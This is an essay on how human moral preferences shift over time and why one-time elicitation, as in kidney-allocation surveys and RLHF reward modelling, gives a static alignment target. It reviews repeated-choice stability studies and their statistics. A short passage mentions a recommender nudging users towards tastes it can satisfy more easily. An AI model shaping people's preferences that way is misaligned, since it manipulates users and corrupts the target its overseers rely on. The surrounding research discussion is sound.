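# How Human Moral Preferences Change Over Time, and Why That Complicates Aligning AI Systems to Them

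## How moral preferences become training targets

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. Much of this work relies on asking groups of people what they prefer. Researchers fit a statistical model to the answers, then build or train a system to satisfy that model. Some of the questions are moral, such as which of two patients should receive a kidney or whom a car with failed brakes should hit. A moral preference is a person's ranking of such options on moral grounds.

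Moral preferences change over periods ranging from days to centuries. People answer differently on a bad day, reconsider after an illness or a long argument, and disagree with their grandparents. Recently, some have also begun to form their views in conversation with AI systems. Collecting people's answers only once doesn't show any of these changes, and collecting them again wouldn't settle which changes an AI system should follow.

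### From a survey to a decision

*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) gives three reasons for leaving a moral decision to a computer: some decisions come too fast for a person, some are individually too minor to bother a person with, and some are part of a calculation too large for a person to do. Kidney exchange, the paper's subject, involves such a calculation. Patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors, and an algorithm searches for the set of swaps that yields the most transplants. Sometimes several sets tie for the most, so there must be some way to choose among them.

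Freedman and colleagues recruited 289 people through an online labour platform and asked them to choose between fictional patients who differed in age, drinking and general health. Getting people to state or reveal their preferences is called elicitation, and a question with two options is a pairwise comparison. The researchers turned the choices into priority weights, which they tested only in a simulated kidney exchange, as a proof of concept.

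The best-known exercise of this sort is the Moral Machine, a website built to study how people decide between outcomes when a self-driving car cannot avoid a crash. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used the site's data to design a decision system. They took 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people, about 14 from each. Their method fits a model to each person's answers and merges these models into one summary of everyone's preferences. A car facing a dilemma would apply a voting rule to this summary, but only if technical solutions and legal constraints had all failed to settle the matter. The procedure does not include asking the same people again later.

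*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) describes one-time elicitation of moral preferences as the standard approach to building morally aligned AI, and cites both the Moral Machine and the kidney study as examples.

### The Bradley-Terry formula

To get from choices to a target, researchers need a rule that connects the two. A common one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every option a score and turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person picks one option over the other. For kidney patients, Keswani and colleagues make the score a weighted sum of the patient's features, so that the difference d between patients A and B is

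d = (weight of feature 1) × (A's value − B's value) + (weight of feature 2) × (A's value − B's value) + …

and the probability of choosing A is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

In an example with invented patients and weights, patient A would gain 10 more years of life from the transplant than patient B but has waited 4 years less. If each life year counts 0.10 and each year of waiting 0.20, then d = 10 × 0.10 − 4 × 0.20 = 0.2, and the probability of choosing A is 0.55. If the waiting weight rises to 0.30, d falls to −0.2 and the probability to 0.45, so the decision flips to B. The tipping point is a waiting weight of 0.25.

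*Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) points out that an algorithm built on the 2020 kidney method will always save a patient with the higher-scoring profile over one with the lower-scoring profile. A slight preference in the survey, such as a gap between 0.55 and 0.45, thus becomes a fixed rule for breaking ties, and a modest shift in one weight reverses the rule for every pair of this kind.

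Under this formula, a person whose weights never change will still give two different answers about half the time when faced with the example above twice (2 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.495). A switched answer on a hard question is therefore very weak evidence that the person's values have changed. A researcher using only this question would need several hundred answers at each date to tell a waiting weight of 0.20 from one of 0.30, which is why real surveys spread their questions over many different pairs.

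The fitted weights reflect both how much a person cares about each feature and how consistently they answer. If tiredness makes someone more erratic across the board, all the weights shrink in proportion. Halving both weights in the example lowers the probability of A to 0.52, but A is still the more likely choice. Only a change in the ratio between the weights can flip the decision. In principle, this makes it possible to distinguish inconsistency from a change of values, but tired people may also start to ignore minor features, which also changes the ratio.

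(Noothigattu and colleagues used a close relative, the Thurstone-Mosteller model, which assumes that the random part of each judgment follows a normal curve. The same points apply.)

### RLHF and DPO

Engineers train chatbots with a longer version of this procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) divides it into three steps. First, engineers sample outputs from a language model and ask human evaluators to judge them, most commonly by choosing which of two they prefer. Second, they fit a reward model, which can score any output, to these judgments. Third, they adjust the language model by reinforcement learning so that its outputs score well, often with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The reward model typically uses the Bradley-Terry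 formula again, but a neural network computes the score from text, whereas the kidney example adds up a few features.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons, with a loss that raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) note in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* that, with or without a separate reward model, the training signal is fixed when the data is collected and does not update automatically during deployment.

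### Where the static-target assumption gets in

The static-target assumption is that preferences measured once will still be the right target later. Few researchers would defend it in those words, but ordinary design decisions introduce it at three points.

Freedman and colleagues ran their experiments between autumn 2016 and summer 2017, so their weights reflect whatever was influencing participants' judgments at the time. A survey in another year might have produced the same weights or different ones, and we can't tell which from a single wave of data.

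The next step is to fit a model to the answers. Freedman and colleagues estimated a single set of scores from all respondents' pooled answers. Casper and colleagues object that current techniques treat disagreement between evaluators as noise, so the majority wins. The same thing happens when one person's answers change over time. Suppose half of someone's answers in a data set date from when they gave waiting a weight of 0.20, and half from when they gave it 0.30. In the example above, that person picks A half the time overall, so the fitted model shows a tie, which was not their view at either time. In the usual formalism, each piece of feedback depends on a human, an example and random noise, and there is no term for time. In an appendix, Casper and colleagues propose a fuller version with a term for context, because people's behaviour varies over time.

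Finally, the target stops changing when training ends. A deployed system keeps optimizing for the answers its evaluators gave, even if their views, or anyone else's, have since changed.

Companies often repeat RLHF in rounds, as Casper and colleagues note, but this does not by itself account for changing preferences. They usually collect new labels because training moves the language model towards outputs on which the reward model is inaccurate. If engineers simply add these labels to the old ones, a change in the evaluators' preferences between rounds is still treated as noise. Personal assistants with memory are a better counterexample to the picture above, because they can continually revise their estimate of a user's preferences. Tomašev and colleagues nonetheless count them as a second form of the same assumption, because such an assistant takes its current estimate as the target and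 makes no allowance for how the user may change.

### Five reasons why answers change

Suppose someone chooses patient A in March and patient B in September. At least five things could explain this, and the recorded choices would be the same in each case. Keswani and colleagues regard this as a fundamental limitation of learning from choices, and want researchers to collect people's reasons as well.

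One explanation is noise, variation that reflects no change in what the person values. Casper and colleagues mention boredom, fading attention and time pressure, and add that evaluators paid per example have an incentive to cut corners. Noise occurs over minutes and hours. A system should not follow it, and familiar remedies include better working conditions, quality checks, more answers per question and training methods that tolerate errors.

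Averaging more answers does not help if the person had no settled preference to begin with. People often form a preference while they answer, which the psychologist Paul Slovic called the "construction of preference". *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews the evidence. People favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate, and their stated preferences vary with whether a researcher has them choose, rate or price the options. An average of such answers therefore depends on the mix of wordings the researcher used. Choosing can also change the preference itself, since people tend to value an option more once they have picked it, especially when their initial preference was weak. The sensible course here is to keep presenting cases until the answers settle, and to align with the later ones.

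When people's moral judgments change, it is hard to tell whether they are constructing their preferences or the change is just noise, and a mistake has serious consequences. Keswani and colleagues describe people who consider fewer features of the patients as a study goes on. These people may be tired, in which case their early answers are the ones to trust, or they may equally have worked out what matters to them, which would make their later answers better.

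Revision happens when a person gives up a settled view after reflection, new information or an experience such as illness, a process that may take weeks or years. It is the clearest candidate for legitimate change, meaning change that an aligned system ought to follow, although what qualifies is disputed. Revision calls for a new training target, or at least for giving recent answers more weight than old ones. Robust methods that suit noisy answers would do harm here, because they can discard the first signs of a real change of mind as errors.

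When other people or AI systems influence someone's moral preferences, designers cannot decide how to respond from that person's answers alone. They also need to know how the change came about. A friend's good argument may lead to a revision that a system should respect. But if a recommender nudges its users towards tastes it can satisfy more easily, a designer who updates the target after every nudge rewards the nudging. In that case, the remedy may be to restrict the influence and leave the target unchanged.

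Finally, a population's answers can change without anyone in it changing their mind. Kanwal and Tran cite the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who argued that early life conditions shape people's core values and that a society's values shift as younger generations replace older ones. This shift takes decades, and researchers who went back only to their original participants would never see it. They would need a new sample, and they would have to decide how much weight to give the newcomers' answers. Generational change is also easy to leave out of a simulation. Tomašev and colleagues keep the same people throughout theirs, and they accept that their results therefore hold only within a generation.

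### How the literature describes the problem

Casper and colleagues included changing preferences among the open problems of RLHF in 2023, but only in one sentence, where they wrote that people's preferences are intricate, depend on context and "evolve over time". The sentence appears under the heading that an individual's values are difficult to represent with a reward function. They classify that difficulty as fundamental, meaning that a full solution would require something other than RLHF, though they call this classification marginal in an appendix. By contrast, they consider careless mistakes by evaluators tractable.

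Later authors discuss this fault at much greater length, and they differ on how widespread it is. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, say that some research treats values as static or singular, such as work that represents privacy as a set of predefined preferences. Kanwal and Tran say that most approaches take preferences as fixed, while Tomašev and colleagues say that preferences are "usually" taken this way. None of them gives a count, so we can safely conclude little more than that the practice is common.

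*AI Finds A Way* (2026) suggests that keeping systems aligned may require periodically eliciting preferences from the people affected, for example through voting, and using the results to update the systems' behaviour. It calls the development of reliable methods for this an active area of research. Repeating the elicitation would replace outdated preferences with current ones. With fresh samples, it would also pick up generational replacement, and it should detect many of the cases where people have sincerely changed their minds. It would not correct for an AI system's influence on people's preferences, since people whose views a system has shifted will report the shifted views.

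Kanwal and Tran argue that eliciting people's preferences also influences them, and that alignment should govern how AI systems affect the way preferences develop. They consider this development acceptable only if it is coherent, grounded in evidence, protected against manipulation, and endorsed by the person on reflection. I find it hard to see how anyone could apply these criteria without judging whether a particular change of mind was a good one. Engineers could avoid that judgment when they used pairwise comparisons.

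## Asking the same kidney question again

The most direct way to test the static-target assumption is to ask someone a question, wait, and ask it again. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) showed people the same few pairs of kidney patients up to 20 times in two weeks and asked which patient in each pair should get a kidney. Keswani and an overlapping team followed in 2025 with more participants and more complicated patients. In both studies, people rarely changed their answer when one patient had a clear advantage, but changed it fairly often when the choice was close. Most people seem to have leaned one way and sometimes answered the other, which is closer to noise than to a change of mind, although the measure both teams used can't prove this.

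### Ten sessions in two weeks

Boerstler and colleagues ran two studies through Prolific, an online recruitment platform. In each session, a participant saw 60 pairs of fictional patients and chose which patient should receive the only available kidney. Most pairs were random combinations of features. Two were attention checks, in which one patient would lose years of life by having the transplant. Six pairs appeared in every session, once in Study One and twice in Study Two. Study Two had sessions on five days a week for two weeks, so someone who finished it saw each of these six pairs 20 times.

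The researchers wanted fresh judgments rather than remembered ones, so they randomly swapped the patients between left and right and shuffled the order of the features. In Study Two, participants also had to confirm every choice in a window, which should have caught accidental clicks. They changed fewer than 2% of their choices at this step.

This is one of the repeated pairs from Study Two, which Boerstler and colleagues label S2C2:

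| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained from the transplant | 10 | 20 |
| Elderly dependents | 1 | 0 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 3 |
| Weekly hours able to work afterwards | 20 | 40 |
| Weight | Underweight | Obese |

Patient B would gain twice as many years and could work twice as much. Patient A has waited longer and has an elderly person to look after.

Both teams summarise the repeated answers as response stability, which they calculate for one person and one pair:

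response stability = (times the person chose the patient they chose more often) ÷ (times they saw the pair)

Someone who picks Patient A in 8 of 10 showings has a stability of 80% and a response instability of 20%. Stability can't fall below 50%, because it counts whichever patient the person picked more often. It also slightly overstates how consistent people are, since one patient usually gets picked more often by chance. Someone who tossed a coin at every showing would average about 62% over 10 showings and 59% over 20.

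Boerstler and colleagues analysed the 52 people in Study Two who gave at least half of the 600 answers requested. The first three pairs in this table were meant to be easy, and the last three controversial.

| Pair | Share of all answers for the more popular patient | Average response stability |
|---|---|---|
| S2U1 | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| S2U2 | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| S2U3 | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| S2C1 | 63.2% | 85.8% |
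| S2C2 | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| S2C3 | 71.9% | 87.9% |

Only 5 of the 52 never changed an answer to any repeated pair. On the controversial pairs, individual scores ranged from 50% to 100%.

Study One, with 19 people in the analysis and simpler patients, gave a weaker version of the same result. The researchers had again designed three pairs to be controversial, but participants mostly agreed about two of them, with 92% of answers going to the same patient. Stability was 94–95% on those two pairs and about 90% on the third, which divided people 59% to 41%. So people change their own answers more often on pairs that divide the group.

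### More people and harder trade-offs

The groups of 19 and 52 people were small, so Keswani and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger scale. They recruited 1,410 people through the survey company Qualtrics and analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three of five sessions. Sessions were about 45 hours apart on average, and those who completed all five took a little over eight days. The patients now had eight features: child dependents, life years gained, drinks per day before diagnosis, past violent crimes, obesity, working hours after the transplant, years on the waiting list, and the chance of rejecting the kidney. Each session again had 60 pairs, six of which were shown twice in every session.

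The team graded these six pairs by how much the features conflicted. In two pairs, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In one of these, Patient A would gain 15 years of life to Patient B's 10 but did worse on everything else, including two violent crimes to B's none. In another two pairs, two features favoured each patient and the other four were equal. In the last two, four features favoured each patient. In one of those, Patient A had waited longer, could work more, had no violent convictions and was of normal weight, while Patient B had four children to A's two, would gain five more years of life, did not drink and was slightly less likely to reject the kidney.

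Average instability ranged from 6% to 20% depending on the pair, and it was lowest on the two pairs in which seven features pointed the same way. The highest figure exceeds any in Boerstler and colleagues' tables, and the real gap is probably a bit wider, because participants here saw each pair only six to ten times. Over six showings, even someone answering by coin toss would give their more frequent answer 66% of the time on average. The extra features may have made people less stable. Differences in recruitment may also have contributed, since Boerstler and colleagues took only people with an approval rating of at least 98% on earlier Prolific tasks. The published figures don't separate the two effects.

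### What makes an answer unstable

Three results from Boerstler and colleagues count against carelessness, at least in its simplest form, as the reason people changed their answers. Carelessness is the obvious explanation to check because the researchers were paying strangers to read 60 similar-looking tables in one sitting.

The near-perfect stability on easy pairs is evidence against random clicking. Someone clicking at random would miss the obvious patient half the time, so an instability of 1% or less means at most about 2% of those answers were random clicks. The same people in the same sessions were unstable 12–14% of the time on the controversial pairs. But this comparison doesn't rule out skimming. In S2U1, four of the five features favour Patient A, so a tired participant who reads only one or two lines will usually get it right, but in S2C2 the same participant's answer depends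 on which lines happened to be at the top.

The response times also help show whether skimming explains the changed answers. When Boerstler and colleagues kept only answers that took at least 3, 6 or 9 seconds, stability in Study Two did not improve (it went from 93.1% for all repeated pairs to 92.1% for the slowest group). On all three controversial pairs, people were slower when they answered against their own usual choice. For S2C2 they took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds when they gave their usual answer, and the median rose from 6 to 8 seconds on all three pairs. Keswani and colleagues also found slightly lower stability where people took longer. The higher medians mean that the slowdown did not come from just a few long pauses, such as when someone looks away from the screen, so people appear to have hesitated before they switched.

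Participants seem to have hesitated when the two patients were closely matched. Both teams fitted Bradley-Terry weights to each person's answers and used the gap between the two patients' scores to measure how hard the choice was for that person. Answers were less stable when the gap was smaller. On Study Two's controversial pairs, the rank correlation between gap and stability was 0.54, which is fairly strong for data of this kind.

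Each of these analyses has a flaw that the other mostly avoids. Boerstler and colleagues estimated the weights partly from the repeated pairs themselves. Anyone who wavered on a pair therefore pulled its estimated gap towards zero, which builds in some of the correlation. Keswani and colleagues used only the other pairs, but they left the weights at their fitted size. An erratic person's weights are all small, which makes every choice look hard for them. Boerstler and colleagues removed this problem by scaling everyone's weights to the same overall length. Since the association appears in both analyses, it is probably real.

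Keswani and colleagues take such associations as evidence that instability is more than random noise, because it is connected to how people deliberate. I think this goes too far. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, people with fixed weights would still switch often on close pairs and very rarely on clear ones, so we'd expect the closeness result even if noise were the only cause. The result therefore doesn't show whether people's weights were also changing.

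Boerstler and colleagues also counted the features on which the two patients differed, because they suspected that long lists of differences overload people's memory. They found no convincing sign of this. The three controversial pairs in their study have five differences, but so does S2U1, which has a stability of 99.0%. Keswani and colleagues' easiest pairs also have many differences, with the patients differing on all eight features. Conflict between the features seems to matter more than their number.

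Keswani and colleagues instead asked how many features a person relies on. They fitted a model to each person's answers and computed the entropy of the feature importances, which is 0 when one feature has all the importance and rises as the importance spreads more evenly. People with higher entropy were less stable. Going by the published coefficient, someone who relies equally on four features would be about 8 percentage points less stable than someone who relies equally on two. Weighing many considerations may make people waver, but the causation could also run the other way. If someone answers erratically, a model fitted to their choices will tend to spread small, meaningless weights over all the features, so their entropy will be high even if they never consciously weighed eight features at once.

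None of this is causal evidence, as Boerstler and colleagues say. Nobody has yet tested how making the same people's choices closer, or their sessions more tiring, affects their answers.

### Indifferent, torn or leaning

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), a study of how language models handle these dilemmas, describes disagreement and hesitation as widespread in studies of people's kidney allocation choices, even under controlled conditions. The surveys by Boerstler and Keswani and their colleagues required participants to pick one patient, which left them no way to express hesitation.

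This allows a more charitable reading of the changed answers. Suppose a person considers two patients and finds their claims equal. They have to choose one, so they pick A on Monday and B on Thursday. They have given different answers without changing their mind, and their way of deciding is consistent. Boerstler and colleagues raise this possibility and reply that the choice still matters to the patients, since one of them gets the kidney. A system that helps with such decisions would therefore need to model when a person is indifferent, so that it doesn't treat an arbitrary choice as a judgment.

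I think the reply is correct but somewhat beside the point. The patients care about the outcome, which is a good reason to design the tie-break carefully, for instance by using a fair lottery. But their concern doesn't affect whether the participant's preference was stable, which is what the indifference reading is about.

A better objection comes from the spread of the scores. People who are truly indifferent should choose as if tossing a coin, and nearly nine in ten people choosing that way would score below 70% over 20 showings. On each controversial pair in Study Two, fewer than ten people scored that low. (The paper's counts add up to 55 people instead of 52, so they are approximate.) Many more scored between 70% and 99%. These people had a favourite and chose it most of the time, so strict indifference can account for only a minority of the unstable participants, and "weak preference"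 better describes the rest.

Even some of the low scorers may have been torn rather than indifferent. An indifferent person thinks ten more years of life and a dependent parent are equally good reasons, while a torn person has no idea how to compare them. Neither team tried a simple way to tell them apart, which is to improve one patient very slightly, say by one extra year of life. This should tip an indifferent person firmly towards that patient, but someone who is torn will probably stay torn. The distinction matters for alignment because indifference is a settled view that a system can act on, whereas someone who is torn hasn't yet formed a view for the system to follow and may still form one.

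### Why the least stable answers are the most useful

Dropping the close pairs and keeping only the reliable answers would throw away most of what the survey can teach. In the invented example from the previous section, each year of life counted 0.10 and the question was whether a year of waiting counted 0.20 or 0.30. In an easier pair, Patient A would gain 20 more years than B but has waited one year less. The probability of choosing A is 0.86 with the lower waiting weight and 0.85 with the higher one, so an answer to this pair reveals almost nothing about which weight a person uses. On the close pair in that example, the same change in weight moved the probability from 0.55 to 0.45, which flipped the majority answer.

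The formula makes this exact. If p is the probability of choosing A, the information that one answer carries about a feature's weight is

(difference in that feature)² × p × (1 − p).

The term p × (1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. At p = 0.99 it is about 0.01. With the same feature differences, an answer to an even pair thus gives about as much information as 25 answers to a lopsided one. But p × (1 − p) is also the variance of the answer, so the more informative questions have less stable answers. Boerstler and colleagues explain this in terms of the decision boundary, which separates the pairs where a person favours A from those where they favour B. Only cases near the boundary can locate it, and people waver on those cases.

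The formula assumes that people's answers vary randomly around fixed weights. If a bad mood makes someone harsher on drinkers for an afternoon, their answers to close pairs will mostly reflect the mood, and collecting more answers in the same session won't help. For this reason, Boerstler and colleagues advise repeating difficult questions on different days when the stakes are high. They accept single sessions where people's preferences are clear, or where 80–90% stability is good enough.

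The same trade-off appears when people compare ordinary chatbot answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a 2026 paper on how language models should use what they remember about a user, 10 participants judged 75 pairs of responses a second time after three days. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of cases, but in only 17 of 29 (58.6%) where they had originally found one response slightly better. The researchers then tested their models only on pairs where people had found one response much better. This makes the test cleaner but leaves out the choices that would show exactly where people draw the line.

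### What pooling hides

Most surveys of this kind don't measure how stable each person's answers are, because they pool everyone's answers. For S2C2, 52.9% of the pooled answers favoured Patient A, and anyone who saw only this number would probably conclude that people had no clear preference between the two patients.

Two different kinds of group could have produced this near-tie. In one, everybody is torn and picks A about half the time, which would give an average stability of about 59%. In the other, everybody has a firm favourite and slightly more than half favour A, which would give 100%. The observed average was 86.4%, much closer to the second. If we assume for simplicity that all participants were equally stable, about 54% leaned towards A and 46% towards B. The near-tie was mainly a disagreement between people who each had a fairly steady view.

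A model fitted to the pooled answers would be the same in both cases, but the cases call for different policies. Always picking A goes against nobody's considered view if everyone is torn, but if people are divided, it overrules nearly half of them every time such a pair comes up.

Pooling also makes the winner look more secure than it is. Participants in Study Two answered against their own favourite in 13.6% of the showings of S2C2. If the researchers had asked the same 52 people just once, a rough calculation suggests that Patient B would have had the majority about one time in five. This problem shrinks with thousands of respondents because individual inconsistencies cancel out, so large surveys are a defensible way to measure what a population prefers. Boerstler and colleagues point out that this doesn't help a decision aid built around one doctor's values, because there are no other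 people's answers to average. They also warn that merging the answers of a divided population can drown out minority views.

### Changed answers outside kidney allocation

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) had already found similar instability in a different kind of moral question. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, they gave 288 people, nearly all of them British, six dilemmas in which one person's death would save five others. Participants rated whether the agent should act on a seven-point scale, and did so again 6–8 days later. On average, 14% moved from one side of the scale to the other, with a range of 8–20% across the dilemmas. Another 11% moved onto or off the neutral midpoint. Across all six dilemmas, 46% of participants never switched sides.

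These percentages cannot be compared directly with the kidney figures, because a reversal is a difference between two answers, whereas response instability compares each answer with the one the person chose most often. The means and spreads that Boerstler and colleagues report allow a rough conversion. If two of a person's answers to the same controversial kidney pair were picked at random, they would differ about one time in five. That rate is at the top of the range for the dilemmas, as might be expected, since the kidney surveys had no neutral option.

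Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also asked whether people had changed their minds for a reason. They brought 241 of the participants back for a third round, on the assumption that someone who has been persuaded will stay persuaded. Mostly, the changes didn't last. People who had switched sides on a dilemma between the first two rounds had about five times the odds of switching again before the third. Only 16% of participants said they had changed their mind about any dilemma after thinking about it or discussing it, and this group accounted for about 19% of the reversals. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong acknowledge that people are not very good at reporting why their judgments change, so I would put more weight on the repeated switching, which is what we would expect from people who are close to undecided. Rehren's *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* compared such dilemmas with two standard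 moral questionnaires and found similar stability in all three, again with changes that reasons could not easily explain.

The kidney data could support the same kind of check, but response stability can't provide it, because the formula ignores the order of the answers. A person who picks A five times and then B five times may well have changed their mind for good, and a person who alternates almost certainly hasn't, but both score 50%. In Study Two, Boerstler and colleagues also showed each pair twice within a session, and their single stability figure combines switches within a session, which are hard to call a revision of values, with switches between days. To look for lasting change, both kidney teams instead fitted a separate model to each session.

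### Who answered, and over how long

All of these participants were members of the public judging imaginary patients, and Boerstler and colleagues' participants came mostly from the United States. Doctors who allocate organs might give more stable answers because they have thought about such cases for years, or less stable ones because they would know how much the survey leaves out about each patient. Kidney patients have far more at stake than either group.

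Only 29 of the 82 recruits in Boerstler and colleagues' second study gave all 600 answers, and only 132 of the 1,410 people whom Keswani and colleagues recruited completed five valid sessions. People who finish a repetitive survey are probably more conscientious than those who leave, so the published figures probably understate how unstable the general public's answers are. Even with the features shuffled, some people must also have recognised a pair they had seen a dozen times and repeated their earlier answer, which would lower the measured instability further.

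The kidney studies and both of Rehren's studies also share an author or adviser, the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong. In an earlier, independent study, Helzer and colleagues repeated sacrificial dilemmas after at least eight days and found the same overall correlation between sessions (0.66) as Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong.

Nobody seems to have repeated identical kidney pairs with clinicians or patients. The nearest equivalent covers a much longer period. Bringedal and Isaksson Rø (2024), in *How stable are moral judgements?*, surveyed Norwegian doctors in 2008, 2014 and 2021 and asked whether access to scarce organ transplants should depend on a patient's responsibility for their own disease. Overall agreement barely changed, from 19% in 2008 to 22% in 2021, but many doctors gave a neutral answer, and among those who took a side, agreement rose from 35% to 51%. In 2014, agreement with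 nearly all the survey's statements about patient responsibility was roughly double that of the other years. The wording was the same, but that year's questionnaire opened with three scenarios on that subject, and Bringedal and Isaksson Rø think that reading them first made doctors more willing to count lifestyle against a patient. Although 520 doctors answered all three times, the published results give only the share of the group that agreed each year, which could stay level even if many doctors switched sides in opposite directions.

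## What unstable answers do to a model trained on them

Both kidney teams fitted a separate model to each person's answers from each session. Models of the same person disagreed on a fair share of pairs, and both teams took this as a sign that people change how they decide between sessions. Some people probably do, but each session has only 60 answers, so two models of the same person will differ somewhat even if that person never changes. The published figures suggest a small real drift over about a week, and much more noise and fitting error.

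### One person, several models

Boerstler and colleagues trained a model on each session and ran it on every possible pair of patients, 6,561 in Study One and 5,760,000 in Study Two. They then counted how often two models picked the same patient. They used both logistic regression, which is closely related to the Bradley-Terry formula, and random forests, which average many decision trees and can learn rules that a weighted sum of features can't express.

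For comparison, the researchers invented a perfectly consistent participant. In Study Two, this participant gives the kidney to whoever has waited longer. Ties are broken in order by who has more elderly dependents, who would gain more years of life, who is less obese, and who could work more. They applied this rule to the pairs that real participants had seen and fitted models to the resulting answers.

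| Average agreement between models: random forests (logistic regression) | Study One | Study Two |
|---|---|---|
| Different people | 75.2% (79.9%) | 73.4% (77.7%) |
| Same person, different sessions | 80.9% (84.8%) | 79.6% (82.7%) |
| Invented consistent participant, different sessions | 88.3% (90.3%) | 88.6% (89.3%) |

The random forests for the invented participant make different predictions on 11.7% of pairs in Study One and 11.4% in Study Two, although the participant's rule never changes. For real people, the figures are 19.1% and 20.4%. By this comparison, fitting a model to so few answers accounts for 61% of people's apparent inconsistency in Study One and 56% in Study Two. With logistic regression, the shares are 64% and 62%.

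These shares are rough, because some rules are easier to learn than others. Under the invented rule for Study Two, waiting time alone decides three out of four random pairs, and a model can learn that quickly. Someone who weighs all five features against each other has a more complicated rule, so models trained on their answers would probably disagree more often, even if the answers were just as consistent.

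Medical researchers see this problem in models that predict patients' risks. According to *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, another sample of the same size from the same population can produce a very different model, which may give the same patient a very different predicted risk. *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm* gives an example with 456 cases, over seven times the number of answers in a kidney session. For some individuals, the uncertainty around the predicted risk still ranged from about 0 to 1.

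That leaves a gap of 7 to 9 percentage points between real people and the invented participant. Boerstler and colleagues take it as evidence that participants change their decision-making model across sessions. But the invented participant never makes a mistake. A fairer comparison would be with someone who has a fixed rule but sometimes answers against it. Neither kidney team simulated such a person.

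Noisy answers would explain the whole gap between the invented and real participants, without any change of mind, if they lowered each model's accuracy by about 6 points. Suppose each model matches a person's rule on a share *a* of pairs, and the models' errors are unrelated. Two models then agree on a² + (1 − a)² of pairs, so the invented participant's 88.6% corresponds to models that are right about 94% of the time, and the real participants' 79.6% to models that are right about 88% of the time. In Study Two, about 7% of answers to the repeated pairs went against the person's usual choice. At that rate, a session of 60 answers would contain about four of these, mostly on the informative close pairs. A loss of 6 points seems plausible, but only a simulation could confirm it.

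In an appendix, Boerstler and colleagues shuffled each participant's data 30 times and trained a model on each shuffle. Even the best and worst of the models they compared agreed on 90–98% of pairs, so the result doesn't depend on a lucky random seed. But each shuffle reuses the same answers, so the check can't show how much a model trained on 60 new answers from the same person would differ.

Boerstler and colleagues were surprised that people agreed with themselves only about 6 percentage points more than with strangers. The gap was small partly because the comparison was uneven. The models used to compare different people drew on all of each person's sessions, up to 600 answers, while those used to compare a person with themselves drew on one session each. A model based on less data agrees less with any other model. If the team had used single sessions throughout, different people's models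 would have agreed on roughly 65% of pairs, assuming again that the errors are unrelated, and the gap would have been about 15 points.

### Model stability and the four groups

Keswani and colleagues measured the same thing but corrected it for chance. They fitted a logistic model to each session, compared two sessions' models on 10,000 random pairs, and calculated

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

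A score of 1 means identical predictions, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If chance agreement is 50%, the logistic models in Boerstler and colleagues' second study score about 0.65 for real people and 0.79 for the invented participant, so even perfect consistency can produce a score well below 1. Keswani and colleagues have no perfectly consistent participant for comparison. Their patients have eight features instead of five, so each model has more weights to estimate from the same number of answers, and a consistent person would probably score even lower.

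They also tracked how each person's model entropy, the spread of importance over the features, changed between sessions. The importance scores are Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction among the features. With each feature's share written as s,

entropy = −(s₁ ln s₁ + s₂ ln s₂ + … + s₈ ln s₈).

Two equally important features give an entropy of 0.69, and eight give 2.08.

Keswani and colleagues then split the 404 participants at the median of response stability and again at the median of model stability, which gave four groups.

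| Answers | Models | People | What happened across sessions | Proposed mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Entropy started low and fell | They relied more and more on their most important feature |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Entropy started higher and fell | The same, while their second most important feature lost weight |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Entropy stayed high | They kept weighing many features, with little real change |
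| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Entropy was highest, and feature importances moved a lot | They reweighted the features, judged each case separately or answered partly at random |

"Stable" here only means more stable than the median participant, so about half the sample would count as unstable even if everyone had been almost perfectly stable. The published formula also adds up model stability over consecutive sessions without dividing by the number of sessions. If the formula was applied as published, the 86 people with only three valid sessions were more likely to be classed as unstable.

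Few people were stable on one measure and unstable on the other, and the rank correlation between the two measures was 0.65. Noise alone would produce a correlation like this, because erratic answers directly lower response stability and also make each session's model less accurate.

The evidence that the least stable group reweighted its features is weaker than it looks. Keswani and colleagues summed the squared changes in feature importance from each session to the next and found that the total rose strongly with the number of sessions (r = 0.74). But a running total of squares can't fall. If someone's weights never changed but their answers were noisy, each session would yield slightly different importances, and the total would still rise. Comparing each later session with session 1 would be a better test, because that distance should stay about level under constant noise and grow under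 drift.

The closest published result is that models from two sessions agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart (rank correlation −0.12). Noise that stayed constant over time would not cause this. The effect is faint, though, and the longest gaps always involve someone's earliest session, when they were still getting used to the task.

Falling entropy is more informative, because noisier answers would tend to raise it. The people with stable answers either came to use fewer features or, with practice, made fewer mistakes applying the same rule.

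### Prediction errors and the noise limit

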